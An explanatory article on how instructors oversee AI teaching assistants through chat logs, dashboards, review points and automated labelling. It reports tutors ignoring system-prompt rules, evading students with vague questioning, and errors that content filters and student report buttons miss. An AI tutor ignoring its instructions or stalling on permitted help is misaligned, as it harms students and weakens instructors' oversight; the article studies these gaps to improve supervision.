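# How instructors oversee AI teaching assistants: dashboards, review and correction

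## What does it mean for an instructor to oversee an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers students' questions or coaches them through problems in a particular course. Universities often call it an AI teaching assistant. Students chat with it privately, and the instructor (the teacher, lecturer or human tutor responsible for them) takes no part. Oversight is anything the instructor does to find out what happens in the chats and to change it, such as reading them, checking the tutor's answers or altering how it responds to future students. The usual tool is a dashboard, a screen that summarises student activity.

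### How a course tutor works

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It has no built-in record of a particular course's notation, syllabus or deadlines, so an AI tutor for a course needs additional software to supply them. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for an introductory programming course. The student types a question into a web page. A program called the prompt manager can add the text of the exercise and the code the student is editing, and it sends everything to OpenAI's model. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before any student message.

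Instructors can write a system prompt in ordinary language. *LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025) presents a GPT-5-based homework tool for statistics courses. The instructor can edit its base prompt, switch to another model and supply a worked solution that the model is instructed never to give to students. Such instructions do not constrain a model as strictly as program code would. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 instructors who had designed their own AI tools. One had rewritten the prompt several times, but the tutor kept answering discussion questions it should have left to the students.

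Most course tutors also use retrieval, which means the software looks up passages in the course materials and gives them to the model to answer from. It converts each passage of the notes, handouts or textbook into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the student's question, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The answer can then cite its sources, which *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) counts as a benefit because students can trace a claim back to the course text. Retrieval makes an answer more likely to fit the course but cannot guarantee that it is correct, since a passage can closely resemble the question and still deal with a different case.

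Oversight depends above all on the log, the stored record of students' requests and the tutor's replies. *61A Bot Report* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a homework assistant for a large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Each request contains the standing prompt, the homework problem, the student's code, any error messages and up to three earlier exchanges. The course staff's server sends the request to GPT-4 and stores it with the reply. The designers chose single hints over open conversation, partly because they feared that an unmonitored chat could do harm. For tutors that do hold conversations, a transcript is the full text of one conversation, and a session is one continuous episode of a student seeking help.

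### What moves out of the instructor's sight

Instructors learn about their course, as well as their students, from the questions students ask in class and office hours. In *INSIGHT* (Thys, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2025), teaching staff at Hasselt University in Belgium said they judged how well students understood the material by the number and kind of questions they received. They feared losing this information if students asked ChatGPT instead, especially staff who had just launched a master's programme with entirely new courses. Five instructors of large computing courses similarly said in *From Misunderstandings to Learning Opportunities* (2025) that they often used the class forum to spot problems, especially near deadlines and in new courses.

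Counts from several courses show fewer forum posts or office-hours visits, though none comes from a controlled comparison. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (Ellis, Farghally and colleagues, 2026) reports that forum posts in a second-semester programming course at Virginia Tech fell from 990 to 334 between spring 2024 and spring 2025, and office-hours visits fell from about 4.7 to 2.4 per student. Visits rose to about 3.1 per student the next autumn, when the course openly allowed chatbots but students could look through their marked tests only in office hours. Robert Bray reports in *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) that his office-hours visitors dropped from around six a week in 2022 to about three a quarter in 2023.

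At Berkeley, homework questions on the forum fell from 344 per 1,000 students in spring 2023 to 88 in spring 2024, the first term in which everyone had the bot from the start. The drop is smaller when compared with the autumn terms before the wide release, which had 141 questions per 1,000 students in 2022 and 126 in 2023, although Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues treat autumn and spring students as separate populations. They list the staff's reduced view of student difficulties among the bot's drawbacks.

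Students in Bray's course had used ChatGPT, which leaves the instructor no record. An instructor is better off with a course tutor that keeps a log. The log may even capture questions that students wouldn't have brought to office hours. One instructor in the 19-university trial thought students asked the chatbot things they were embarrassed to ask a person. But the log covers only what students choose to type into the tutor. Thys and colleagues warn that students who know staff are monitoring their questions may take some of them to another chatbot, which would give staff a skewed picture of what the class understands.

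Instructors can lose personal contact with students who take their questions to an AI tutor. A University of Southern California instructor told the student newspaper, the Daily Trojan (2026), that he used to get to know students by working through problems with them, but that now one or two at most come. Mistakes are also harder to catch. When a human assistant makes a mistake on a class forum, the instructor and the other students can see it and reply. In a private chat, only the student who asked sees the answer, and she may not know enough to notice a mistake.

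### Record, summarise, judge, correct

Oversight of private chats has four steps, and an invented case shows where it can fail. Lena, an introductory statistics student, is working at ten on a Sunday evening on a 95% confidence interval for the mean of twelve commuting times. She asks the tutor what number to multiply the standard error by. The tutor retrieves a handout on intervals for cases where the population standard deviation is known, and answers 1.96. Lena has estimated the standard deviation from her twelve values, so she needs the multiplier from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which is 2.20. Her interval is therefore 11% too narrow. She thanks the tutor and hands in the homework.

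The software records the exchange. A minimal log holds the student's question and the answer, which is enough for an instructor to see that 1.96 is wrong. To see why the tutor made the mistake, the instructor needs a fuller log that also holds the handout passage and the system prompt in use that evening.

The next step is to summarize the chats, because nobody will read every chat from a class of several hundred. *Stan* (2026), a course assistant for thermodynamics, pools student queries in this way to identify common misconceptions. Lena's chat is grouped with forty others under "confidence intervals" and counted in a bar chart. If the summary only counts topics, it doesn't show the error, although the log still contains it.

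On Monday the instructor notices the long bar, opens a few of the chats behind it and recognises the wrong multiplier. This is the judging step, and it requires someone who knows both the subject and what the class has covered by week five. A second language model can make a first pass, but it adds another source of mistakes.

Correction can then take several forms. Lena needs to hear that her interval is wrong. The tutor will keep giving the same answer until someone changes the handout, the prompt or the stored reply. If many of the forty chats show the same confusion, spending ten minutes on it in the next lecture may help more than correcting Lena or the tutor. INSIGHT, the prototype from Hasselt, labels each question by topic, groups similar ones into a list of frequent questions, and lets staff edit the model's answers before later students read them there. Thys and colleagues had not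 yet tested its usefulness in courses when they described it in 2025.

### Before, during or after the answer

A person can oversee the tutor at three points. In pre-send review, someone approves, edits or replaces each message before the student sees it. In live steering, the instructor watches during class and changes how the tutor behaves while students work. In log review, the instructor reads summaries or transcripts after students get their answers, as Lena's instructor did.

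| Point of intervention | Delay for the student | Work for the instructor | Does the student see the error first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-send review | Until a reviewer is free | Every message, at the hour students write | No, if the reviewer notices it |
| Live steering | None | Full attention during class, on top of teaching | Usually the first few students do |
| Log review | None for the answer; hours or days for the correction | As much or as little as the instructor chooses | Yes |

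Under pre-send review, Lena would have received 2.20 if a reviewer had been working on Sunday night and had known the difference. In *Oversight in Action*, Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2024) say this kind of review is often impractical where students expect instant replies. They used it on a class forum at the University of Auckland, where people are used to waiting. The AI drafts a reply in private, and the instructor edits and releases it. Review before sending is also possible in live chat. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British school trial in which human tutors checked all 3,617 drafts from Google's LearnLM model.

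The Berkeley log gives an idea of how much time that would take in a big course. Students there made 105,689 requests over two terms, with a peak of 291 in an hour. If a reviewer needed one minute for each, the job would take about 1,760 hours, and five people would have to work at once at the busiest time. Reading the whole log afterwards would take just as long, but an instructor doing log review can stop after fifty chats. This makes the workload manageable and leaves the catch rate (the share of all the tutor's errors that a reviewer finds) undetermined.

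*AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a useful half-way arrangement, in which the AI posted its answers straight to the forum of a large university course and instructors then endorsed, edited, commented on or deleted them. By late November 2025, 154 students had asked 569 questions there, many at weekends, when staff were less available. A student may still read an error before an instructor corrects it, but the correction appears where she and her classmates will look again. In a private chat, the instructor has to send the correction separately, to a student who may have closed the window days ago.

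### Is the tutor right, and is the student learning?

Dashboards tend to mix two aims. One is to supervise the tutor by checking whether its answers are correct and fit the course, and whether it follows its instructions. The other is to supervise the student by checking whether they are learning, stuck or copying. Both draw on the same log, but a screen that serves one aim well can fail at the other.

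A dashboard that tracks the student would show that Lena asked a sensible question, got a reply and finished her work, but not that the reply was wrong. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents MRDash, a prototype that has this limit by design. It summarises how the student used the AI but hides the AI's answers for privacy. An accuracy check on the tutor has the opposite limit. It would pass a chat in which a classmate pasted in the whole exercise, got a flawless solution and submitted it.

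The aims also require different data. An instructor looking for the wrong multiplier needs the tutor's exact words but not Lena's name. To help Lena, the instructor needs her name, and a short description of the difficulty might be enough. INSIGHT offers students an anonymous mode that shows staff the data without names. This works for finding the tutor's errors but prevents staff from following up with individual students.

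Instructors can check both the student and the tutor by reading whole transcripts, if they keep both in mind. In LLteacher, the instructor grades homework by reading the full conversation, including any mistakes the tutor made, but a person who is grading mostly looks at the student. The same applies to Mike Kentz, a former teacher. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 that he grades students' chats with AI and caps them at around ten messages to keep the reading manageable.

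### From progress reports to chat views

Intelligent tutoring systems, the rule-based programs that schools used well before language models, take a student through a problem step by step, mark each step and offer hints. Two of these programs for school mathematics, Cognitive Tutor and Mathtutor, already had reports for teachers. In 2016 Aleven, Xhakaj and colleagues, in *Developing a Teacher Dashboard For Use with Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, set out to turn these kinds of reports into something a teacher could act on. They designed for both "next-day" use, when the teacher prepares a lesson, and "on-the-spot" use, while the class works.

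The idea came from a computer lab where a class was practising equations. The teacher, walking around, saw student after student make the same error. The software flagged it and helped each student recover, but she stopped the class and explained at the whiteboard why the step was wrong. Aleven and colleagues wanted teachers to be able to step in like this more often. In their design sessions, two teachers asked for short lists of the students and misconceptions most in need of attention, but on reflection said they would find the lists hard to trust without seeing the raw data.

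Aleven and colleagues considered only measures of the student, such as skills mastered, time stuck on a problem, frequent errors and overuse of hints. That focus made sense for software whose developers had set the rules for right and wrong steps in advance and could test them before any class began. A language model composes a new answer each time, so checking the tutor became a continuing job. With early course chatbots, some of this checking happened in the open. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) recounts that Jill Watson began in 2016 by answering on the general class forum alongside human assistants. Private chat removed that audience, and school products now let teachers view the chats instead.

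According to Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?*, a teacher can open any past conversation with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, from the class roster. Conversations flagged by the moderation system carry a red notice and trigger an email. Khan Academy's guide to the teacher tools describes a separate tool that lists the topics a student has discussed. In Buzz, a learning platform from Agilix, teachers can also intervene to a limited extent by blocking a chat over content such as self-harm, hiding past chats from the student, or leaving comments for other staff. Buzz also provides an AI-generated overview of trends across the class. Flags of this sort pick out unsafe content, so a polite, well-written wrong answer about confidence intervals would not trigger one.

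Mindjoy, another school platform, shows more signals per student: the number of conversations and messages, an AI-assessed learning status such as "exploring" or "struggling", the tone of the messages, and a bell icon for moderation events. These signals, described in Morgan's help page *Viewing Student Activity on Tutors*, are all about the student. Morgan's second help page, *How to view student chat history*, describes a rare signal about the tutor. When a student gives a reply a thumbs-down, the teacher sees an amber badge beside the student's name and the reply highlighted in the transcript. This works only if the student can tell that the reply was poor, which Lena could not when she thanked her tutor for 1.96.

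## Which tutor failures are there to catch, and do students notice them?

Some of a tutor's bad replies are much easier to recognise than others. The tutor may get a fact wrong, misread what the student wrote, teach correct material badly, or contradict the course while otherwise teaching well. Occasionally it may produce something harmful or overlook a student in distress.

### Errors of fact

The multiplier of 1.96 that Lena received is a factual error. Anyone who knows the subject can check it against a table without knowing anything about Lena or the rest of her chat. Published rates of factual errors range from about one message in 700 to half of all chats, even though these errors should be the easiest to count.

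The low figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the British school trial in which human tutors found five errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. The high figure comes from a criminal law course in Australia. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes SmartTest, a GPT-4 tutor that Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane tested in 2023, with about 35 students in each of five rounds. The two academics, one of whom ran the course, judged the chats themselves. When students worked through short scenarios, such as whether the accused was guilty of theft, 40% to 54% of chats contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. With simple short-answer questions, 6% to 27% did.

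Part of the gap arises because LearnLM's rate is per message and SmartTest's is per chat. If one reply in twenty is wrong, about 40% of ten-reply chats will contain an error. The subject also matters, since a theft scenario has no single number to check. The Wollongong instructors counted misleading feedback as well as false statements. They later replayed some of the bad exchanges with newer models, including GPT-4.5 in 2025, and saw no consistent improvement. This replay can't give an overall error rate for the newer models, and if anything the comparison should favor them, since the instructors had picked cases that the old model got wrong.

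A tutor can also be wrong in the same way every time. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice physics questions, 100 times each, and compared its choices with the answer key. It was right in 76% of trials on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. Of the 20 mechanics questions, it got 11 right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it picked the same wrong option in all 100 trials, so a student who asked again to check would have got the same wrong answer. The model had to reply with a single letter, and newer models have since replaced it, so the percentages are already out of date.

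### Misread answers

Suppose a pupil solving 2x + 6 = 10 halves everything, writes x + 3 = 5 and gets x = 2. The tutor accepts only subtracting 6 as the first step, so it replies that her first line is wrong. Even if it then solves the equation correctly, it has told her that she made a mistake when she hadn't. SmartTest sometimes made the opposite error, affirming a student's wrong answer before giving the correct one.

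*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) could tell right answers from wrong ones in 2,262 maths exchanges. The models recognised 44% of the right answers as right when they saw only the student's last message, but only 20% when they saw the whole chat. They caught more of the real mistakes with the whole chat, but only because they were more likely to call any answer wrong. The larger models behind most course tutors may do better.

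A model that is good at spotting mistakes may still fail to identify the misconceptions behind them. Lee and colleagues asked the same models to match wrong answers to a list of 55 known misconceptions. The best model picked the right misconception 55% of the time. The model that scored highest at spotting mistakes in the mixed exchanges did so about a quarter of the time, even with retrieval.

### Poor teaching and clashes with the course

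*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct reply that does harm. A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2. The tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out every step, which leaves the student nothing to work out. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to check.

Some older models often gave away the answer. For *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), human annotators read model replies to pupils who had just made a maths mistake. GPT-4 gave away the answer in about 47% of its replies, and Anthropic's Sonnet in about 5%. Designers now commonly forbid this in the system prompt. For example, LearnLM's prompt in the British trial included instructions not to give the student the answer and to ask only one question at a time.

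Rules like these can cause the opposite failure. If Lena says she doesn't know what a standard error is, the tutor might ask what she thinks it is. When she says she has no idea, it might ask what the word "error" suggests to her. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a benchmark for school maths tutoring that covers models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, calls this evasion by vague questioning. It puts the rate of this failure at 23.4%, compared with 4.8% for factual errors, even though it counts misread answers as factual errors.

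A reply can also be true and well taught but wrong for the course. Say Lena's class moves on to comparing two groups and uses a t test that assumes equal variances, because the exam uses that version. The tutor teaches her Welch's version, which doesn't need that assumption and which many statisticians prefer, and she loses marks for using it. An outside expert reading the transcript would see nothing wrong, so the instructor has to catch this kind of failure.

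Hazra and colleagues count such cases as failures of "instructional alignment", meaning the reply departs from the task's goals or framing. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model among the eleven they tested, failed in this way on about 20% of single questions in maths, physics and chemistry. In chats of five to eight turns, it failed on 63% to 80%, depending on the subject. Hazra and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke failures, so these are not rates for an ordinary class. Three other language models judged the replies.

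Averaged across models, false or misleading content fell from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in longer chats, while failures in what Hazra and colleagues call the pedagogical relationship, such as too much trust in the tutor or dependence on it, rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. The longer chats also used different prompts, which escalated step by step, so length alone may not explain the change. Still, an instructor who reads only the first exchange of each chat will probably miss much of the poor teaching.

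### Harmful content and missed distress

Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, serves mainly low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 of its users had a short chat with GPT-3.5 about how practice builds ability before starting their maths exercises. An automatic filter scored the messages from 0 to 1 for content such as harassment, sexual language or threats. No message from the model scored above 0.044, and the researchers who monitored the chats found none objectionable. Students' messages scored as high as 0.989, though the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000.

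The model's failures were in how it responded to students. The researchers reviewed chats in which the filter had let borderline student messages through. In 40 of these chats, a student had written something that called for caution or a correction, and in three of them the model ignored it or equivocated. This suggests that, at least in this setting, a monitor for harmful content should check the students' messages more closely than the tutor's.

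Rori's chats had at most ten turns and a fixed topic, which gave the model few chances to make mistakes. A message that suggested self-harm would have ended the chat and alerted staff, but in 8,755 conversations this high-risk alarm went off once, over violent language unrelated to self-harm. Because no pupil made a serious disclosure, the researchers could not measure how often a tutor misses one. A tutor might miss a disclosure when a pupil stuck on fractions writes that everyone would be better off without him, and it replies that mistakes are part of learning and offers another problem. A filter for harmful language would not flag that reply.

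### Why poor teaching is hard to see in a log

In 2025 BEA, a workshop on language technology in education, ran a competition to test whether software could grade a tutor's teaching. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes the four rubrics that human annotators applied to replies to a pupil's maths mistake. For each rubric, the annotators answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no". More than 50 teams then built programs to predict these answers.

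A year later, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, applied the rubrics to four newer models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. They trained a small language model to do the judging.

| Rubric | What a good reply does | Best program in 2025, out of 100 (Kochmar and colleagues) | Tutor scores in 2026, lowest and highest model (Al Hannan and colleagues) |
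|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Recognises that the student has made a mistake | 71.8 | 91.5–100% |
| Mistake location | Points to where the mistake is and what it is | 59.8 | 72.5–78% |
| Providing guidance | Gives a correct and relevant hint, explanation or question | 58.3 | 85.5–90.5% |
| Actionability | Makes clear what the student should do next | 70.9 | 46.5–63.5% |

The 2025 scores are macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, so a program can't score well by always choosing the most common one. A program that always answered "yes" on mistake identification would be right 74% of the time but score only 28.

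The tutors of 2026 nearly always recognised the mistake but often failed to give the student a next step. Both findings need caution. Every dialogue in the BEA data contains a mistake, so a tutor that found fault with everything would get full marks for recognising mistakes. Lee and colleagues found this effect when they gave their small models the whole chat, which raised scores on the BEA data but lowered them on the exchanges that included right answers. The finding about next steps relies on Al Hannan and colleagues' judge, which had matched the reference labels for actionability only 70% of the time.

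In one of the BEA dialogues, a pupil has to find the next smallest digit in 3591 after 1. She answers 9 and gives a confused explanation about tens and hundreds. One tutor reply explains that the place of a digit doesn't matter here and that the answer is 3. This is true and clear, and the annotators passed it on the first two rubrics and on guidance, but they failed it on actionability because it left the pupil nothing to do. A better reply asked her which of 3, 5 and 9 is smallest if she looks at them as single numbers. An instructor skimming a log for mistakes would have no reason to stop at the weaker reply.

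Programs that search for keywords do no better. Jain and Rengarajan (2025), in *Emergent Wisdom at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, found that their keyword-based model could mistake "Do you think this is correct?" for a clear next step, though the question only expresses doubt. General language models are unreliable too. In *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 66% of the time, averaged over the four rubrics. Maurya and colleagues had earlier found that the ratings of Prometheus2, a model built for grading, tended to run opposite to people's on most aspects of teaching. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) takes that result as a sign that model judges are unreliable on the finer points of tutoring.

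People agree with each other more, but not completely. Six BEA annotators reached 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of their labels are debatable. In the dialogue that gave the programs the most trouble, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 sweets and 21 brownies. The pupil correctly works out that each person gets 6, 9 and 3, then rejects the result because the numbers differ. GPT-4 tells him that his numbers are correct and that the question doesn't require them to be equal. The annotators gave this reply a "no" on all four rubrics, which seems harsh, since it explains his misunderstanding.

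An instructor who expects every AI reply to pass every rubric is setting a standard that expert human tutors don't meet either. In Maurya and colleagues' data, expert tutors recognised the mistake in 76% of their replies and gave a clear next step in 76%. GPT-4 recognised the mistake more often (94%) but gave a clear next step less often (46%). Novice tutors gave a clear next step in less than 2% of their replies.

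The rubrics also miss some failures because they grade one reply at a time. If a tutor asks six sensible questions in a row, each one can pass, and only someone who reads the whole chat will see the problem. Scoring whole chats is difficult too, because the results depend on how success is measured. Lee and colleagues ran 2,250 tutoring chats with simulated students and then gave each student a new problem. The tutoring counted as successful in 42% of chats when they required an exact match with the expected answer, but in 81% of the same chats when a language model also gave credit for sound reasoning.

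### What students notice

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners catch a tutor's mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, Lena's subject, and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The rate was this low even though they had an online textbook and search engines to check against, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small cash bonus for reports.

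Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap, and practice problems in the same session don't measure what people would remember by an exam. In another experiment, students who practised with ChatGPT did no better on a later test than those who practised alone, and The Hechinger Report mentions chatbot errors as one possible reason.

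Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is little help to someone new to a topic, as Lena was. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Errors hurt performance on the practice problems more for women and for people who knew less about the subject. An instructor who relies on students to flag errors will therefore hear least from some of those who most need help.

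Students do much better when someone asks them outright whether an answer is right. Deutsch and Oca gave 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two of them wrong, and asked them to judge each one. The students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21% of the right ones. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students do not reliably detect such errors, but in their figures rejecting a right answer was the more common mistake. These students had taken the relevant course or were taking it, and their whole task was to judge the answers, whereas Lena was trying to finish her homework. The engineering students who used AI most often were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which fits with the statistics experiment, where people who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more accurately.

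Changing how the tutor writes can help somewhat. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried two changes. Shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors of logic, but no more inclined to consult other resources. The other change was to express uncertainty in every reply, which can't show learners which replies to doubt. It led them to adopt fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, with mixed effects on what they learned.

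For an individual student, then, a report button is weak protection. It can do more for a class if the tutor repeats its mistakes. If each student who meets an error independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, ten students will produce at least one report 80% of the time, and forty almost certainly will. Real classes will probably do worse, because the 15% rate was measured with a cash bonus on offer and because an error that fools one beginner is likely to fool the next for the same reason.

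An instructor who encourages students to be more suspicious will also get more false alarms. If 5% of a tutor's replies were wrong and students judged them as the engineering students did, about four in five flags would be on correct replies. Students will also seldom flag poor teaching, because a student who asks about 3x + 5 = 20 and receives the full solution has got what she wanted.

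## How are thousands of chats turned into something an instructor can read?

Students report few of an AI tutor's mistakes, so the instructor has to look for them in the chat log, which in a large course is far too long to read. Software can shorten the log in stages. It records the chats, removes personal details, splits the messages into sessions, labels each message by type, groups the questions by topic, writes summaries and raises alerts. Each stage discards some information, and any mistakes it makes carry over into later stages.

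MRDash, a 2026 prototype from Kyushu University in Japan, covers most of these stages. A tutor AI chats with the student inside the university's learning platform, and a reflection AI reviews the stored dialogue after the session. The reflection AI counts how many questions of each type the student asked, writes a short summary and lists possible risks. Ma and colleagues hide both the students' words and the tutor's replies.

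### Recording the chats and removing personal details

Instructors can't recover anything the software leaves out of the log. Dange and Lopez (2026), in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, analysed a semester of chats between students and a study bot in a modern physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington. Of about 62 students, 47 agreed to take part, and the rest used an identical bot that kept no log. The researchers then deleted the bot's replies, timestamps, duplicates and every message under 20 characters, which left 1,504 student messages.

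That is reasonable for a study of what students ask, but a dashboard built the same way couldn't reveal the tutor's errors, because it would leave out the tutor's words. It would also lose messages such as "still wrong" or "1.96? thanks", which show what the student made of the answer. Duplicates can be informative too, since a student who asks the same thing three times is probably stuck.

In MRDash, a data filter between the chat and the database removes sensitive information and applies the course's own rules about what to keep. The reflection AI works only from the filtered data. If a student writes that she has fallen behind because her father is ill, a strict filter may delete the reason, which is what the instructor would most want to know. Even after filtering, students aren't anonymous, because the dashboard lists them by name and student number. Ma and colleagues describe the filter's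 purpose but don't report how well it works.

Tests on maths tutoring transcripts suggest that it is difficult to filter out personal information. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,000 sessions that a tutoring platform had already cleaned with Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft. A language model did most of the audit, using instructions the researchers had refined on a sample. Presidio had missed 159 names. It can recognise the name in "hey Olivia" but miss it in "hey olivia". It had also removed non-personal information from about 65% of the messages it altered. In one, it seems to have mistaken the decimals of 9351 ÷ 7 = 1335.8571 for a driving licence number. An instructor needs those digits to check a tutor's arithmetic.

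Names can be ambiguous too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redact or Keep?* that "Riemann" may refer to a student or to a Riemann sum. They compared several methods on transcripts from two tutoring companies, one with short question-and-answer sessions and one with long lessons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given each transcript whole, found 77% of the personal details in the short sessions but only 39% in the long ones. Presidio found more (82% in the short sessions and 91% in the long ones), but most of what it removed didn't need removing.

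In the best method, two small models first marked everything that might be personal. A larger model, a version of Google's Gemma that can run on a laptop, then looked at each case in context and decided whether to remove it. This method found about 98% of the personal details in both sets, and about 93% of its removals were correct in the short sessions and 95% in the long ones. The school can run it on its own computer, so it doesn't have to send the transcripts to another company. Because the method misses about 2% of the details, some names will remain in a log of thousands of chats, and the school should keep treating the cleaned log as confidential.

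### Deciding where a session ends

Many students keep one chat window open for weeks, so the software has to decide where one help session ends and the next begins. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Students Engage Alike*, did this for a tutor used in 200 classes at ten institutions. They started a new session after 15 minutes of silence, then had a language model split sessions further wherever the topic changed. They tested the method on chats that students had opened from a particular quiz question or slide, where the boundaries were roughly known, and it scored 0.9 out of 1. The method divided 188,463 exchanges into 113,255 sessions, an average of fewer than 1.7 exchanges each, so most sessions contain little to summarise.

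The 15-minute cutoff is a choice, and other researchers divide sessions differently. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025), which uses general course logs, notes that there is no set rule and uses 25 minutes, the estimated time for one task. It also drops sessions with only one event, which in a chat log would delete many genuine questions. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) groups prompts by exercise instead of by time, which turned 1,290 prompts into 635 sessions.

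The choice can change what the instructor learns. Suppose Lena had thanked her tutor for the multiplier 1.96, then come back 20 minutes later to ask why her interval was narrower than the one in the textbook. Under the 15-minute rule, her first session would end with her thanks, and her question would start a second session that doesn't show the cause of the problem. The 25-minute rule would keep both exchanges in one session, giving a reader a fair chance of spotting the wrong multiplier.

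### Labelling messages by type

MRDash sorts students' prompts into detailed types, then groups those types into three categories. Planning covers understanding the task and forming a first approach. Monitoring covers students tracking their own progress and fixing errors. Optimization covers improving a solution. For example, a prompt with a pasted error message counts as monitoring. If most of a student's prompts are like this, the instructor can tell that she used the AI mainly for debugging, but not whether she understood the fixes.

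The categories come partly from an earlier study by much of the same group. For *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected 10,632 exchanges from four runs of a Python course. Two of them independently labelled 334 exchanges, and their agreement on the types of student prompt ranged from 0.79 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa. This is the usual measure for such checks, and it corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

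κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label dominates. If 80% of messages are about debugging, a program that calls every message "debugging" will agree with a person 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80%, so the program's kappa is 0.

The scores from the Python course show that two trained people can apply the codebook consistently. In MRDash an AI applies the categories, and Ma and colleagues did not compare its labels with a person's. Researchers have made this comparison for other tutors, with fairly good results. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), an expert labelled 287 student messages, a tenth of the total, and agreed with the language model at a kappa of 0.78. Agreement can be lower for some labels than the overall figure suggests, however.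 *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) gives separate figures for each label, from above 0.92 for messages that express confusion to about 0.65 for follow-up questions and new context. An instructor could therefore rely more on that system's count of confused messages than on its count of follow-up questions.

The errors may also be skewed in one direction. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) rated 14,637 replies from a GPT-4o-mini tutor in a university AI course on a five-level scale, from no real help to a complete solution. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90). GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest, and it matched the human labels on about 75% of the replies held back for testing. Across the 300, it labelled 57 complete solutions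 as explanations and made the opposite mistake only nine times. It classed 55% of all replies as complete solutions, so the true share is probably higher, and a dashboard using these labels would understate how often the tutor did this.

Some student questions have no clear right label. In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models and three people classify engineering students' questions under four published schemes. One student asked why he couldn't use the drag force to find a shear stress and then substitute it in. Under one scheme, six models labelled this a question about procedure and five labelled it a question about causes, while the three people gave three different labels. Overall, the models agreed with each other somewhat more than the people did (0.53 against 0.47). A developer who checks one model's labels against another's may therefore get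 a reassuring agreement score that is little evidence that either model is right.

Checks against human coders can also make a system look more accurate than it is. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) revised its labelling prompt over eight rounds until it reached a kappa of 0.82 with human coders. Each round drew its test messages from the same pool of 1,500, so the prompt may fit that pool better than it fits new messages. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), a study of teachers' own chats, two trained coders reached only 0.59 on the teachers' requests and 0.30 on the AI's replies. Their agreement later rose above 0.8, apparently once they stopped coding blind and started verifying existing labels, which people tend to accept if they seem plausible.

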